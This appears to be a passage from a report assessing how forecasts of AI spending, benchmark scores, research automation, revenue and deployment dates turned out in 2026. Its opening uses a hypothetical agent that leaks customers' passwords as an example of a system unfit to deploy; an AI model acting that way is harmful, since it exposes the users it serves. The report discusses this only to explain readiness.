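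Even with better records, strength in one part of readiness doesn't always make up for failure in another. If an agent does excellent work but leaks customers' passwords, making it more accurate doesn't make it ready to deploy. Someone also has to decide which risks are acceptable, and that decision can change quickly while the chips, the model and its scores stay the same.

### How the forecasts turned out

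Forecasts of spending have been the most accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI predicted that five large companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital assets in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. The prediction assumed that spending would keep growing by 70% a year, as it had since GPT-4's release. Epoch took cash spending and new finance leases from the companies' filings so that it could measure all five the same way (*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*).

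The forecast was off by less than 1%, but the quarter's spending was easy to predict because the quarter was already under way and companies plan it well in advance. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been only 10% too low.

The full-year forecast was a better test. Epoch's trend put 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $770 billion. The first four now expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion, so the trend will be about right if Oracle spends $30–50 billion, allowing for small differences in what each count includes.

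Wall Street analysts expected much less. Goldman Sachs reported that the analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion during one earnings season. The Next Web (2026) describes another consensus that rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The two probably cover different groups of companies, but both sets of analysts had expected growth to slow sooner than it did.

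Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records another forecast, made in June, that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash in the third quarter. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were about $26 billion short, so the forecast was right unless Oracle had a surplus larger than that. Over the first nine months of the year, the four companies' capital spending and operating cash were almost equal, at $496.7 billion and $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

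The trend in combined test scores has also continued so far. The rise of 0.55 a year equals about 13 points on the published Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending the trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 164 for September 2026, or roughly 161–167 given the uncertainty in the trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. This comparison covers only the first year of a three-year forecast and doesn't test the conversion to time horizons.

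Expert panels have done worse at predicting AI results on individual tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for June 2022. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among people with outstanding forecasting records. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

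The forecasters underestimated the gains from better methods on MATH, and a better hardware forecast wouldn't have prevented that error. If each tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, going from 6.9% to 50.3% through compute alone would take about 2,000 times as much. That coefficient comes from a different test, but nobody increased training compute by anything like that in a year. The record score came from a Google model that had extra training on mathematical text, worked through problems step by step and chose its most common answer.

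The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. In early 2026 the project graded the first year and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Its earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while its new one predicts full automation of coding in 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence.

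The model's forecast is still very uncertain, because improving an equation can move it by several years. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives 2032 as his own median for full automation of coding, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. He also adds time to the model's results to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus have moved later too. Its users' median date for the first general AI system was 2031 in late 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait was still more than six years, even though a year and a half had passed. The event hasn't happened, so this change doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong.

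Test scores can therefore improve faster than forecasters expect while AI automates research more slowly than they expect. Practical effects don't always lag behind forecasts, though, as revenue shows. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that leading AI companies' revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have grown from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $73 billion by August, but it reached $105 billion.

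Forecasts of readiness are harder to find and score, but a deployment plan is a forecast by the people who know the system best. OpenAI's October release date for GPT-6.1 Astra and the Pentagon's deadline for Replicator were both wrong, although each organisation knew far more about its own resources than an outside forecaster could.
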